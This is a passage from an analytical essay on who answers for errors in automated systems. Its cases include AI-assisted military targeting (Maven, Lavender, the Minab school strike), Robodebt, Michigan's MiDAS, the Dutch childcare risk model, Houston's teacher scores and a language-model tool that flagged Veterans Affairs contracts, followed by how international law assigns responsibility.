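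The results depended on how much people knew about AI. Those with the least knowledge and experience were slightly inclined to distrust the AI's advice. People who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most.

If this pattern holds for soldiers, a short introductory course could make them trust a targeting system more than they should. Many of Maven's users presumably know only a little about AI. But the participants were members of the public who faced no real danger. A trained analyst might do better than they did, or worse if working through the night at the start of a war.

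The harm from automation bias also depends on how accurate the machine is. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data published in 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%. An analyst who always deferred to that version would have been wrong about 40% of the time overall, instead of 16%. The software may well be much better now, but even a high score at recognising trucks in images wouldn't justify trusting Maven to notice that a database entry is ten years old, which is a different task.

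### Twenty seconds per person

The best-known claims that human review was only a formality come from the war in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to identify suspected militants there. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspects early in the war, and that the army used it despite knowing that it was wrong in about 10% of cases. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man.

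The army denied this account. It said that it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, and that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that it met the requirements of international law.

At 20 seconds each, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. If the 10% error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 of them would not have been militants. Checking that a target was male would have caught the cases where the system had picked a woman, but almost none of the other errors.

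Both sides say that a person approved the targets, but they disagree about what that person did before approving them. If the army has logs of how long each file stayed open and which documents the officer read, those logs could help settle the disagreement by showing whether 20-second reviews were typical.

### How much time 1,000 targets leave

The pressure on reviewers in the Iran campaign is easy to estimate roughly. If $r$ reviewers are on duty at all times and have to check $n$ targets in 24 hours, the average time for each target is

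$$t = \frac{24 \times 60 \times r}{n} \text{ minutes}$$

Ten reviewers on duty around the clock would have 14.4 minutes for each of 1,000 targets a day. Keeping ten on duty takes 30 people working eight-hour shifts, without allowing for meals or meetings. If two reviewers have to check each target independently, each has 7.2 minutes per target. A single commander who approved all 1,000 without sleeping would have 86 seconds for each, slightly less than the 90 seconds the commander took in the warehouse case.

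The number of reviewers is invented, and the calculation leaves out the prewar work of analysts, who had been building lists of Iranian targets for decades. If the final review was spread over 48 hours, ten reviewers would have had 28.8 minutes per target. The calculation shows only what a given pace would require, so an inquiry would need the real staffing figures.

Lack of time doesn't fully explain the Minab strike. Fourteen minutes is long enough to look up a building on a public map or compare two satellite images, but probably too short to also check the legal basis for the strike, estimate how many civilians are nearby and review the choice of weapon. A reviewer in a hurry will skip whichever check seems least likely to matter, and one who thinks Maven detects old data will skip checking the data's age.

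This is why the warnings in the databases were so important. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 targets had carried a warning. Ten reviewers who spent five minutes on each of the other 900 would have used 4,500 of their combined 14,400 minutes, leaving 99 minutes for each target with a warning. That is enough time to discover that one of them was a school. If most of the entries had carried warnings, reviewers would have had far less time for each, and commanders would have had to strike fewer targets or accept more mistakes.

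How many targets to strike was itself a decision. With ten reviewers and two hours for each target, Central Command could have struck 120 targets on the first day. It may have had good military reasons for striking more, such as destroying missiles before Iran could launch them, but those reasons apply better to mobile launchers than to a building that had stood in the same place for years. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

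So whoever set the pace shares responsibility for the quality of the review, even if they never saw the school's entry. Investigators who find that a reviewer missed the school should also ask how many other targets the reviewer had to check that day, because the workload affects whether the duty was fair in Porter and colleagues' sense.

### What an investigator can learn from a signature

A signature on a target shows that a person had the authority to approve the strike and used it. It also gives an inquiry someone to question. If the Pentagon named the approver at Minab, investigators outside the military could start by questioning that person.

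A signature approving a strike doesn't show that anyone checked the target independently. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 buildings on a list are civilian. Reviewers with recent images might catch 16 of them. Reviewers who see only the old database entries might catch none, because every entry looks correct. In both cases, someone has signed for every strike that goes ahead.

An army could test before a war how well its human reviewers catch mistaken targets. During an exercise, it could add to a target list 20 civilian buildings that its records still list as military, then count how many the reviewers reject. If they approved all 20, the army could be about 95% confident that its reviewers catch fewer than 14% of such mistakes. Commanders who saw that result could no longer claim to believe that human approval was an effective safeguard.

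The approver may also have had very little influence over the mistake. At Minab, other people had left the entry uncorrected, kept the analyst's tool separate from the database and decided how many targets to strike on the first day. If an inquiry looked no further than the approver, the approver would become another of Elish's moral crumple zones. An inquiry could also blame the approver too little, since the approver may have been one of the commanders who bypassed the warnings and would then deserve a good share of the blame.

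To tell these cases apart, investigators need the same records of the screen and the approval as in the warehouse case, and need to know whether anyone had ever rejected a target without suffering for it. For Minab, the most useful record may be the one showing who dismissed the warning about old intelligence, if the software recorded it. That person had been told of the specific risk that led to the deaths and chose to go ahead, whereas the person who signed may have seen only coordinates and the name of a naval base.

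## Who answers for automated decisions about citizens

A person approved the target at Minab, but Michigan's unemployment agency often relied on software alone when it accused tens of thousands of people of fraud between 2013 and 2015. The state later acknowledged that it had failed to have a human double-check the computer's conclusions, according to Bridge Michigan (2024).

Civilian cases are easier to study than airstrikes because courts and public inquiries have published much of the evidence. They also allow a comparison between agencies that used rules simple enough to apply on paper and agencies that used models neither the citizen nor the caseworker could understand. If opacity is the main obstacle to finding out who is responsible, the cases with simple rules should have been quick to settle.

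### Dividing by 26

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and aimed to recover overpaid benefits. The size of a benefit depended on what a person had earned in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered a whole year. The Department of Human Services therefore used an average:

$$\text{assumed fortnightly income} = \frac{\text{annual income}}{26}$$

If the average was higher than the income a person had reported at the time, the department asked for an explanation. If it didn't get a satisfactory one, it demanded money back.

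Suppose a waiter earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses the job, and claims benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no earnings. The year's income is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The software would count A$1,000 as unreported income in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, or A$13,000 in all.

Anyone who has worked irregular shifts could spot the flaw in Robodebt's use of income averaging. An expert who advised the public inquiry writes in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that averaging works especially badly for students because the tax and academic years don't coincide. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the judge thought the flaw should have been obvious to the ministers and senior officials in charge. The government had unlawfully claimed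 at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. The scheme was supposed to save money, but AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) puts its eventual cost to the government at A$565 million.

*Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission's report on its investigation into five officials and a former minister, describes how compliance officers had used income averaging long before Robodebt. They used it only as a last resort, after looking for better evidence, usually by contacting the person and other sources. Robodebt dropped that search and averaged the income of anyone who failed to respond. Some of the officials who designed it honestly believed that this made no difference in principle.

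### What the cabinet papers left out

In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015, the minister, Scott Morrison, received a briefing that the scheme would need new legislation. He agreed that the two departments should work on the necessary changes. About a month later, a cabinet committee approved a proposal that did not mention averaging. According to the proposal, the scheme required no legislation and would not change how the government assessed income.

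The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) concluded that nobody could have recognised averaging in that document without already knowing about it. Averaging was only a division by 26, but it was as hidden from such a reader as the weights of a neural network. The National Anti-Corruption Commission thought the omission was less complete, reasoning that the finance department must have realised that only automatic averaging could produce the projected savings.

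By the end of 2016 the formula was publicly known, and critics were saying that averaging was inaccurate and possibly unlawful. The department paused the scheme in January 2017, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, looked into it. In April the Ombudsman concluded that it was consistent with the law, and the scheme resumed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation.

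A tribunal rejected averaging as proof of a debt in many cases, but the government continued using it until late 2019, after the Solicitor-General had advised that parts of the process were unlawful. The readable formula helped outsiders find the error within about 18 months, but stopping it took almost three more years.

### New documents, same formula

When the judge approved an A$112 million settlement in 2021, there was little evidence that ministers or senior officials had *known* the scheme was unlawful. He recalled the saying that one should usually choose a "stuff-up" over a conspiracy as the explanation.

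The public inquiry began the next year. It received more than 958,000 documents from the government and heard 115 witnesses, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. The inquiry published many thousands of these documents. Many had not been available to the claimants' lawyers in 2021, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). The documents gave the claimants grounds to allege that particular officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. In June 2026 the court approved a second settlement, under which the government will pay up to A$548.5 million more.

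The formula was the same in 2021 and 2026. The difference was that, by 2026, an inquiry had forced the government to hand over its emails and briefings. This is strong evidence that institutions create much of the difficulty in tracing responsibility.

Even those documents left gaps in the record. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme quoted emails and briefings at length because direct evidence of what had happened was "so lacking". One dispute concerned a report that the consultancy PwC had substantially completed but never delivered, although the department paid the full price. The Royal Commission found that Kathryn Campbell, then head of Human Services, had told PwC not to provide it. When the National Anti-Corruption Commission later asked PwC for any record of such an instruction, the firm produced eight documents, none of which mentioned one. A spoken instruction may leave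 no record, however simple the software.

### Different standards for the same people

In July 2023, the inquiry used a sealed chapter to refer six people to the anti-corruption commission. The commission at first decided to take no action. Its inspector then found that the commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six, and a new investigation started in April 2025. The investigation's findings came out in March 2026, 11 years after the cabinet committee had approved the scheme.

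The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two of the six, Wilson and Mark Withnell, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled officials at Social Services while they were preparing the cabinet proposal. The commission cleared the other four of corruption.

Neither Withnell nor Wilson will face prosecution as a result of the commission's findings. The commission decided on the balance of probabilities, but a criminal court needs proof beyond reasonable doubt and cannot use key admissions people made during the investigation. Investigators may therefore be satisfied about who did what but lack the evidence to prove it in a criminal court.

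Campbell's case shows how much the outcome depends on the standard used to judge an official. A public service taskforce found that 12 current and former officials had broken the code of conduct 97 times. Campbell was responsible for 12 of the breaches, including failing to make sure that anyone sought legal advice, according to SBS's *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds*. Yet Campbell was one of the four people cleared of corruption. Both findings can be true, because an official can run a department badly without acting corruptly.

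The disagreement about Morrison is harder to resolve. The inquiry held, in passages that the Federal Court of Australia quotes, that Morrison knew the scheme still involved averaging, had recently read that it needed legislation, and "chose not to inquire" why this advice had changed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission replied that the scheme was one of 51 proposals from the same portfolio. Over six to eight weeks, ministers on the committee met for four to six hours at a time and relied on summaries, usually with little regard to the attached proposals. The head of Social Services had signed the proposal for the scheme. The Commission added that if Morrison had asked about the change, officials would probably have answered that they now understood better how the scheme complied with the law. Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings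 regarding Morrison conduct*, welcomed the Commission's response as a rejection of the inquiry's key findings.

The anti-corruption commission's argument is persuasive about honesty but less so about whether the minister did enough. As with the targets in Iran, somebody had decided how many proposals to push through in the time available, and a specific warning about one of them is a good reason to spend longer on it. The commission accepted that ministers are ultimately responsible for what they take to cabinet, but did not think this made the failure a personal one.

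The inquiry recommended that agencies publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts can examine them. Some of its less prominent recommendations might have helped more with tracing responsibility. One was that when a department leaves legal advice in draft, the decision and the reasons for it should be recorded. Another was that the Ombudsman should log communications with any department under investigation.

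### Michigan's fraud accusations

Michigan's MiDAS system looked for fraud among people who had claimed unemployment benefits. It flagged more than 50,000 potential fraud cases in under two years, and an initial state review found a 93% error rate, according to Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017).

Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports at least 20,000 victims, while the Ford School (2024), a school of public policy, puts the number at about 40,000. The lower figure was an early minimum, which may explain the difference. Open Minds also reports that appeals upheld only 8% of the fraud findings. Innocent people may be more likely to appeal, so that figure alone wouldn't prove that the whole system was so inaccurate, but it is consistent with the state's own review.

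The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) recounts how the process worked for one claimant, Grant Bauserman. He collected benefits for about six months until March 2014. In December the agency claimed that he had been ineligible, had intentionally misled it, and owed $19,910 including penalties and interest. He protested online before the deadline. The agency forwarded the protest to the office that holds hearings, which sent it back. The agency took his tax refund in June 2015. It did not review the information he had submitted until September, when it accepted that he had done nothing wrong and returned the money.

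The fault seems to have been ordinary. Records that the Detroit Free Press obtained under the state's freedom of information law point to a problem with importing data. The software often accused people without all the information it needed, according to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*. An engineer could presumably have explained this to Bauserman in a few minutes. But the agency had no person checking the results, and the state auditor found that in 2014 it had not properly notified the people it accused, so some could not appeal in time.

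Bauserman and others sued in 2015. They spent years arguing about whether they had sued too late and whether anyone could claim damages from the state for violating its constitution. Neither question concerned how the software worked. In 2022 the court ruled four to three that people could claim such damages, unless the constitution left enforcement to another branch of government or an adequate remedy already existed. It also held that the state can be liable for its agents' actions, whether or not they followed official policy.

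That ruling allowed victims to seek compensation without first identifying the official who had decided to run MiDAS unsupervised. The state agreed to pay $20 million later that year, and a judge gave final approval in early 2024. The Ford School says the victims waited nearly nine years. Michigan Public (2022) reported that not everyone the state had wrongly accused could claim a share. The settlement didn't establish which individuals were to blame.

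### The Dutch risk score

The Dutch tax authority began using a model in 2013 to decide which applications for childcare benefit to check. *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) describes how the model learned from past examples of correct and incorrect applications and gave each new application a risk score. Not having Dutch nationality raised the score. Officials checked the riskiest applications by hand, but nobody told them why a score was high.

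Much of the harm came after the check, when people applied rules that anyone could read. If parents had made a small mistake, the tax authority could demand all the money back, sometimes tens of thousands of euros. The highest Dutch administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing approach until 2019. A parliamentary committee criticised ministers, officials, parliament and the courts in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. Prosecutors decided not to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority, but the Dutch data protection authority fined it €2.75 million in 2021, partly for using nationality in the model.

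The model made the harsh rules fall more often on non-Dutch parents, which the rules could not have done alone. Suppose that 1,000 Dutch and 1,000 non-Dutch parents apply, and 50 in each group make a mistake. The model sends 10% of the Dutch parents' applications and 40% of the others for checking. If it is no better than chance at finding mistakes within each group, officials will find five mistakes by Dutch parents and 20 by non-Dutch parents. Each demand for repayment will be based on a real mistake, but non-Dutch parents will be four times as likely to receive a demand.

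Neither an official looking at any of those 25 files nor a parent would see anything wrong with the selection. To discover the discrimination, someone would have to compare a large number of scores or learn what information went into them. The discrimination could also reinforce itself. If the authority retrained the model and counted every unchecked application as correct, non-Dutch parents would appear to make four times as many mistakes.

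This obstacle differs from the ones in Australia. The official who reviewed a file could have recognised bad arithmetic, but had no way to recognise a biased selection. The reviewer is therefore less to blame, like Herbert, the manager who trusted a biased hiring system. An investigator would need records showing who chose the model's inputs and who approved the model.

### Scores that teachers could not check

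The Houston school district used software from the company SAS to estimate how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results. The district used the scores in decisions about whether to dismiss teachers, but SAS treated its code and equations as trade secrets. Teachers sued the district in 2014.

A federal judge ruled in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017) that the teachers' main claim could go to trial, because they had no meaningful way to check the scores an algorithm had given them. A typing mistake or a fault in the code could make a score wrong, and because the scores depended on one another, correcting one teacher's could change those of others. The judge did not order SAS to publish its code. Instead, the judge reasoned that a public body unable to reconcile a secret algorithm with fair procedure should stop using it for dismissals,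 which would let the company keep its code secret.

The district settled later that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify. The case took about three and a half years, less than half as long as the one in Michigan. It was quicker partly because the teachers' complaint was that they couldn't check their scores, so they didn't have to prove that any score was wrong or who had caused the error.

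This is a good way to protect people from an opaque system, but it doesn't show who is responsible for an error. A teacher who had already lost a job still wouldn't know whether the score was correct, and nobody had found out whether any mistake came from the school, the district or SAS.

### What Europeans can ask for

European data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice clarified this right in two cases about private companies, but the same law also covers most civilian public bodies.

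In *SCHUFA* (2023), a German woman could not get a loan after a credit-scoring company gave her a poor score. The company described its method only in outline and said the details were a trade secret. It also argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if someone else "draws strongly" on it to decide about a contract. Otherwise, the person might get no explanation, since the lender would not know how the company had calculated the score and the company would say it had not made the decision.

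Under this reasoning, a public agency that buys scores from a contractor might not escape the rules by having a clerk sign whatever the software recommends. How heavily the clerk relied on the score would be a question of fact, much like how carefully officers reviewed targets in Gaza.

The second case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the scoring company had actually applied to her data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. Explaining how different data would have changed the result may be enough.

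The company cannot refuse just because it has trade secrets. It must give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which then weighs the secret against the person's rights and decides how much that person may see. National law cannot settle the matter in advance by always protecting the secret.

A parent in the Dutch case might have learned from such an explanation that the tax authority would not have selected the same application from a Dutch citizen. In Australia, the waiter could have learned that counting each payment in the fortnight when it was earned would remove the debt. Neither would have needed to understand any mathematics to follow the explanation.

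However, the Dutch authority could have argued that its model only chose files for a human check and so made no decision in the legal sense. Countries may also restrict the right by law for purposes such as taxation, social security and national security, if the restriction is necessary and proportionate. And because the right concerns how the system used a person's data, the parent would not learn from it who had put nationality into the model, or who had approved it.

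### The American rules

Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, sets stricter rules for US federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and assess its likely effects, and someone who did not help develop the system must review that assessment. The agency must then monitor the system, train its operators, and make sure a human can step in. Where appropriate, people the system harms must be able to appeal to a human. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the system, though their chief AI officers can grant waivers.

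An investigator could start with the assessment, which should show what the agency expected and how it had tested the system. But the federal personnel office's advice that hiring tools are probably exempt suggests that agencies can read "principal basis" narrowly. The memorandum also doesn't cover national security systems, so it would not have applied to the targeting software in Iran.

More surprisingly, its definition of AI excludes software that follows only rules written by people. A federal agency could therefore adopt a scheme like Robodebt, in which the Australian government wrongly pursued 433,000 people, without carrying out any of these checks. Other laws would still apply, as they did in Australia.

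### A language model reads the contracts

Generative AI lets people write a rule in plain English and have an opaque model apply it. ProPublica's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to "Munch" Veterans Affairs Contracts* (2025) describes how an engineer from the Trump administration's cost-cutting team used a language model to find contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. The model labelled more than 2,000 contracts "munchable".

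ProPublica obtained the code and the instructions. The software had shown the model only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, about 2,500 words. The model had to judge whether the department could do the work itself, although nobody had given it the information it needed. It also valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, when some were worth only thousands of dollars.

Explaining why the model produced the figure of $34 million would require understanding its inner workings. But it processed only the first few pages because of a limit in the code, and the engineer who wrote that code was known and gave interviews. The engineer acknowledged mistakes and said that other people had reviewed the contracts before any cancellation.

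ProPublica found at least two dozen cancelled contracts among those the tool had flagged. This doesn't prove the tool caused the cancellations, since officials might have chosen the same contracts for other reasons. To find out, an investigator would need to know who made each decision and whether they had read beyond the label, and even a perfect explanation of the model's output would not include that information.

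### Comparing the four systems

| | Who could explain a decision? | Who had to answer? | How long did it take? | What broke the trace? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Robodebt** | Anyone who knew about the averaging | The government, two officials for corruption, and 12 current and former officials for breaches of the code | 11 years from approval to the corruption findings | Incomplete cabinet papers, a misled Ombudsman and missing documents |
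| **MiDAS** | Probably engineers who could see the data imports | The state | Nearly nine years until victims had a settlement | No human check and inadequate notices |
| **Dutch model** | Not the officials who checked the files | The cabinet, which resigned, and the tax authority, which paid a fine | Almost eight years from the model's first use to the resignation | Unexplained scores |
| **Houston scores** | Only SAS | The school district, through a settlement | About three and a half years from lawsuit to settlement | Trade secrecy |

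Opacity can't be the whole reason responsibility is slow to settle, because the two systems with simple rules took the longest. But the comparison doesn't show that opaque systems are easier to deal with, because the periods start and end at different kinds of events and the investigators were answering different questions. The judge in Houston only had to ask whether teachers could check their scores. The Australian investigators had to work out what six people had known and intended several years earlier, which would have been at least as difficult if the software had been a neural network.

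Opacity did more damage before the investigations began. Australians who received a Robodebt demand could compare it with their payslips, and critics soon worked out what the government was doing. Dutch parents could not learn from their own files that nationality had affected their selection, and the data protection authority did not publish its findings about this until 2020, seven years after the model came into use. Robodebt officials also could not plausibly claim that the result of dividing annual income by 26 was unpredictable. They argued instead about the law and about who had told whom, and investigators could check those arguments against emails.

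The table also includes only cases that somebody uncovered. It leaves out any agency's opaque model that has treated people unfairly without anyone noticing, so it probably understates the harm that opacity does.

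## Whether the law can assign responsibility without seeing inside the system

Neither the judge in Houston nor Michigan's highest court had to examine how the software worked. Whether a court needs to understand the software depends on what the accuser has to prove. A prosecutor who must prove what an officer intended needs different evidence from a family that only has to show whose missile hit the building.

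To see how much evidence each area of law requires, suppose the army in the warehouse case has lost many of its records. Nobody can find the test report, the log of threshold changes or the version of the model that was running. Investigators know only that the commander approved the strike on the system's recommendation, that the building was a food depot, and that four workers died.

### What the commander intended

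The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians or civilian buildings. In general, the accused must have meant to do this or known that it would happen in the ordinary course of events. A commander who believed the depot was a munitions store meets neither condition, even if the belief was careless.

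Prosecutors have to prove what the commander thought, so they need messages, witnesses and a record of what was on the screen. The model's inner workings have little bearing on this, since even a complete explanation of the 0.74 score would not show what the commander thought. Opacity mostly helps the defence, because a commander who had no way to check a recommendation can more plausibly claim to have believed it.

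Some courts accept less than intent. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Stanislav Galić, a general whose forces shelled and sniped at civilians in Sarajevo, and held that recklessness was enough for the crime of attacking civilians. In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), the legal researcher Marta Bo explains that failing to take precautions isn't a war crime in itself, but that a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness. Bo thinks the failures at Minab were so obvious that the people who planned the strike could hardly deny that they at least accepted the risk. That seems too harsh on a reviewer who saw only an old database entry, but it better describes the commanders who reportedly bypassed warnings that the intelligence was out of date.

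A known error rate raises a harder question. Suppose a commander knows that each building on a list has a one in ten chance of being civilian, and approves strikes on 100 of them. If the errors are independent, the chance of hitting at least one civilian building is

$$1 - 0.9^{100} \approx 0.99997$$

The commander is practically certain to destroy a civilian building but doesn't know which one. A prosecutor could argue that the commander knew a civilian building would be destroyed in the ordinary course of events. The defence would reply that the commander aimed every strike at a building that was probably military. The defence probably has the better argument on this crime, though the same facts might support a charge of launching indiscriminate attacks in a court that recognises that offence.

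Both sides would argue about an error rate, which testers can measure without understanding the model. But the army in the warehouse case has lost its test report. Unless prosecutors found other evidence of what the commander knew, a war crimes case over the depot would probably fail, and it would fail for the same reason if a human analyst had made the recommendation.

### What a general should have known

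Command responsibility, a superior's liability for failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes, looks more promising because the superior need not have wanted the crime. Courts disagree about how much the superior must have known.

The Yugoslav tribunal's statute covered superiors who "knew or had reason to know". In the case of Tihomir Blaškić, a Croat general in Bosnia, the trial judges read this as including what he should have known. The appeals judges reversed them in 2004. They rejected negligence as a basis for liability and required that information giving notice of the offences was actually available to the superior, as Malik and colleagues explain. Article 28 of the Rome Statute is stricter on military commanders, covering those who "knew or, owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known".

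The difference matters most when records are missing. Suppose a general at headquarters never ordered tests on farmland. Under the Blaškić ruling, the general can claim to have had no notice because no report arrived, so generals are safer if they ask fewer questions. Under Article 28, prosecutors could ask why the general never ordered the tests, and the missing report might count against the defence.

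Malik and colleagues doubt that either test solves the problem for autonomous systems. A commander may know what a system could do without having notice of an offence, and a system that acts within seconds may give no warning before the harm occurs.

A more basic difficulty is that both tests concern crimes by subordinates, and a model can't commit a crime. If the commander and the drone crew honestly believed that the depot held munitions, they probably committed no crime either, so there was none for the general to prevent or punish. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the researcher Gerald Mako first argues that command responsibility fails for autonomous weapons because it was designed for human hierarchies, then proposes using it to punish commanders who deploy weapons with foreseeable and serious defects. The first position is closer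 to the wording of Article 28.

Command responsibility would still help in the warehouse case if a member of the drone crew had seen the sacks of flour and fired anyway. A general who had ignored earlier attacks of this kind could then be liable, even if nobody ever found out who had lowered the threshold. But nobody could be held liable under the doctrine without a guilty subordinate.

### The army's acts are the state's acts

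State responsibility, a state's liability for breaching its international obligations, does not require any individual to be guilty. The rules are usually taken from a set of articles that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. A claimant has to show that the conduct is attributable to the state and breached one of its obligations.

Under Article 4, the conduct of a state's organs, including its army, is the conduct of the state. This holds even if soldiers exceed their authority or disobey instructions. So the dead workers' families, or more realistically their government, would not need to know which officer lowered the threshold, because all the officers acted for the same state. The contractor's employees did not act for the state, but the army's choice to rely on their work is attributable to it.

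Some writers think autonomy makes it hard to attribute a weapon's acts to a state. Mako, for instance, argues that this is so when the weapon behaved unpredictably and no human directed it. Malik and colleagues trace such doubts partly to the mistaken use of Article 8, which concerns groups outside the state, such as a militia that a government supports. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the United States was not responsible for everything the Contra rebels in Nicaragua did, even though it had financed, equipped and organised them and helped select their targets. That demanding test does not apply to a state's own army.

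Zigane, in *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?*, agrees that attribution is simple for national armed forces and much harder for armed groups. If a group used AI weapons supplied by a foreign state, a claimant would need to show how far that state controlled the group's operations, and opaque software could make the state's role harder to prove. Zigane prefers the Yugoslav tribunal's looser test, under which helping to organise, coordinate or plan the group's military actions can be enough.

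An older case shows that a court can assign responsibility on incomplete evidence. In 1946, mines in the Corfu Channel, off Albania, damaged two British warships and killed dozens of sailors. Nobody could prove who had laid them. The International Court of Justice still held Albania responsible in 1949, because Albania had watched the channel so closely that it must have known about the mines, and it had not warned the ships. The judges reasoned that when one state has exclusive control over the place where the evidence would be, its opponent may rely more freely on inference.

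An army has similar control over its own logs, so a court might extend this reasoning to the lost threshold log. But in the same case Britain refused to produce some naval orders, citing secrecy, and the judges did not hold the refusal against it. A court can use inference to make up for evidence that a claimant cannot reach, but the ruling gives little reason to expect that a court will punish a state for keeping military secrets.

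A state can also be responsible before anyone fires. Boutin, in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, argues that a state breaches its obligations if it develops or buys a system without making sure the system can comply with international law. Besides paying compensation, a responsible state must stop the wrongful conduct and, where appropriate, guarantee that it won't happen again. For the warehouse model, that could mean withdrawing it until someone has tested it on farmland.

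### When the state pleads an honest mistake

The claimant has to prove both that the strike is attributable to the state and that it was a breach. The state may answer that the strike was a reasonable mistake.

*Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (Pacholska, 2022) gives the example of an army base with an automated defence system that looks for armed people approaching. One evening, villagers carrying machetes for protection flee an attack by an armed group. They approach the base through dark fields and ignore its warning lights and sirens. In one version, the commander asks human sentries to look, they confirm that the villagers seem hostile, and the commander authorises fire. In the other, a fully autonomous system fires without separate confirmation.

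Pacholska argues that the first attack may breach no rule. On this reading, the principle of distinction forbids only attacks that people direct at civilians knowingly or through an unreasonable mistake. If the commander took every feasible precaution, there was no breach and so no responsibility. The second attack was a breach because the army could have checked the target and didn't. The commander chose to use a weapon that would fire without that check, and that choice is attributable to the state.

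Adding a person who approves a strike can make it harder to hold the state responsible, because the approval is evidence that somebody checked.

The legal support for the honest mistake rule is fairly thin. Pacholska cites a commission on claims between Eritrea and Ethiopia, which in 2005 accepted that Eritrean shelling had destroyed civilian property but found no evidence that Eritrea had targeted civilians or otherwise acted unlawfully. In 2017 an English court described the principle protecting civilians as prohibiting *intentional* attacks, and the official positions of Israel, New Zealand and the United States support that reading. Other scholars think a state breaches the rule against attacking civilians whenever it attacks them, whatever its soldiers believed. If they are right, a system's opacity would hardly affect whether the state had breached the rule.

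Pacholska concludes that AI makes no legal difference here. Whether software or a sentry misled the commander, the legal test is whether the commander did what was feasible to verify the target. This is the right rule, but the evidence needed to apply it is harder to get when the source is software. A sentry can at least testify about what was visible from the gate. Whether the commander in the warehouse case was reasonable to trust a red marker depends on how often the markers were wrong and whether the commander could have known. The state held almost all the evidence about that, and in this version of the case it has lost it.

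International law has traditionally not counted a technical failure, such as a missile whose guidance breaks in flight, as a breach. Pacholska also leaves open whether false information from an army's AI-powered surveillance software is a technical failure or a commander's mistake about the facts, and lawyers have not settled the question. If an army could call every wrong classification a malfunction, it would have an excuse for errors that it knew would happen at a predictable rate.

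A claimant can avoid some of these difficulties by focusing on precautions. Armies must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Bo argues that targeting platforms let planners choose their datasets and include functions that flag old data, so failing to configure them properly would itself breach this duty. A two-year-old map that lists an occupied depot as vacant is good evidence of such a failure, and understanding it takes no technical expertise. The missing files would matter much less if the families' government could obtain a dated copy of that map and show that the army had newer images.

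Marques, a researcher in cyber law, thinks opacity will push international law further towards objective tests. It may be impossible to reconstruct what anyone intended in a cyber operation, so lawyers will ask what effects it had and whether they were reasonably foreseeable. Marques also argues that a state can't treat a well-known weakness, such as poisoned training data, as an unforeseeable accident. The argument is mostly about when a cyber operation counts as a use of force, not whether soldiers chose a target unlawfully. Still, foreseeability is a useful test for an opaque system because outsiders can assess it by reading published research and rerunning the system.

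If the families' government did prove a breach, the law would hold the state responsible, but none of the people who acted for it. Enforcement would be a separate problem. Zigane notes that states owe compliance with the basic laws of war to the whole international community, so any state may object to a breach and take lawful measures to end it, such as suspending arms transfers. In practice, states are reluctant to do this to their allies.

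### Making states pay for accidents

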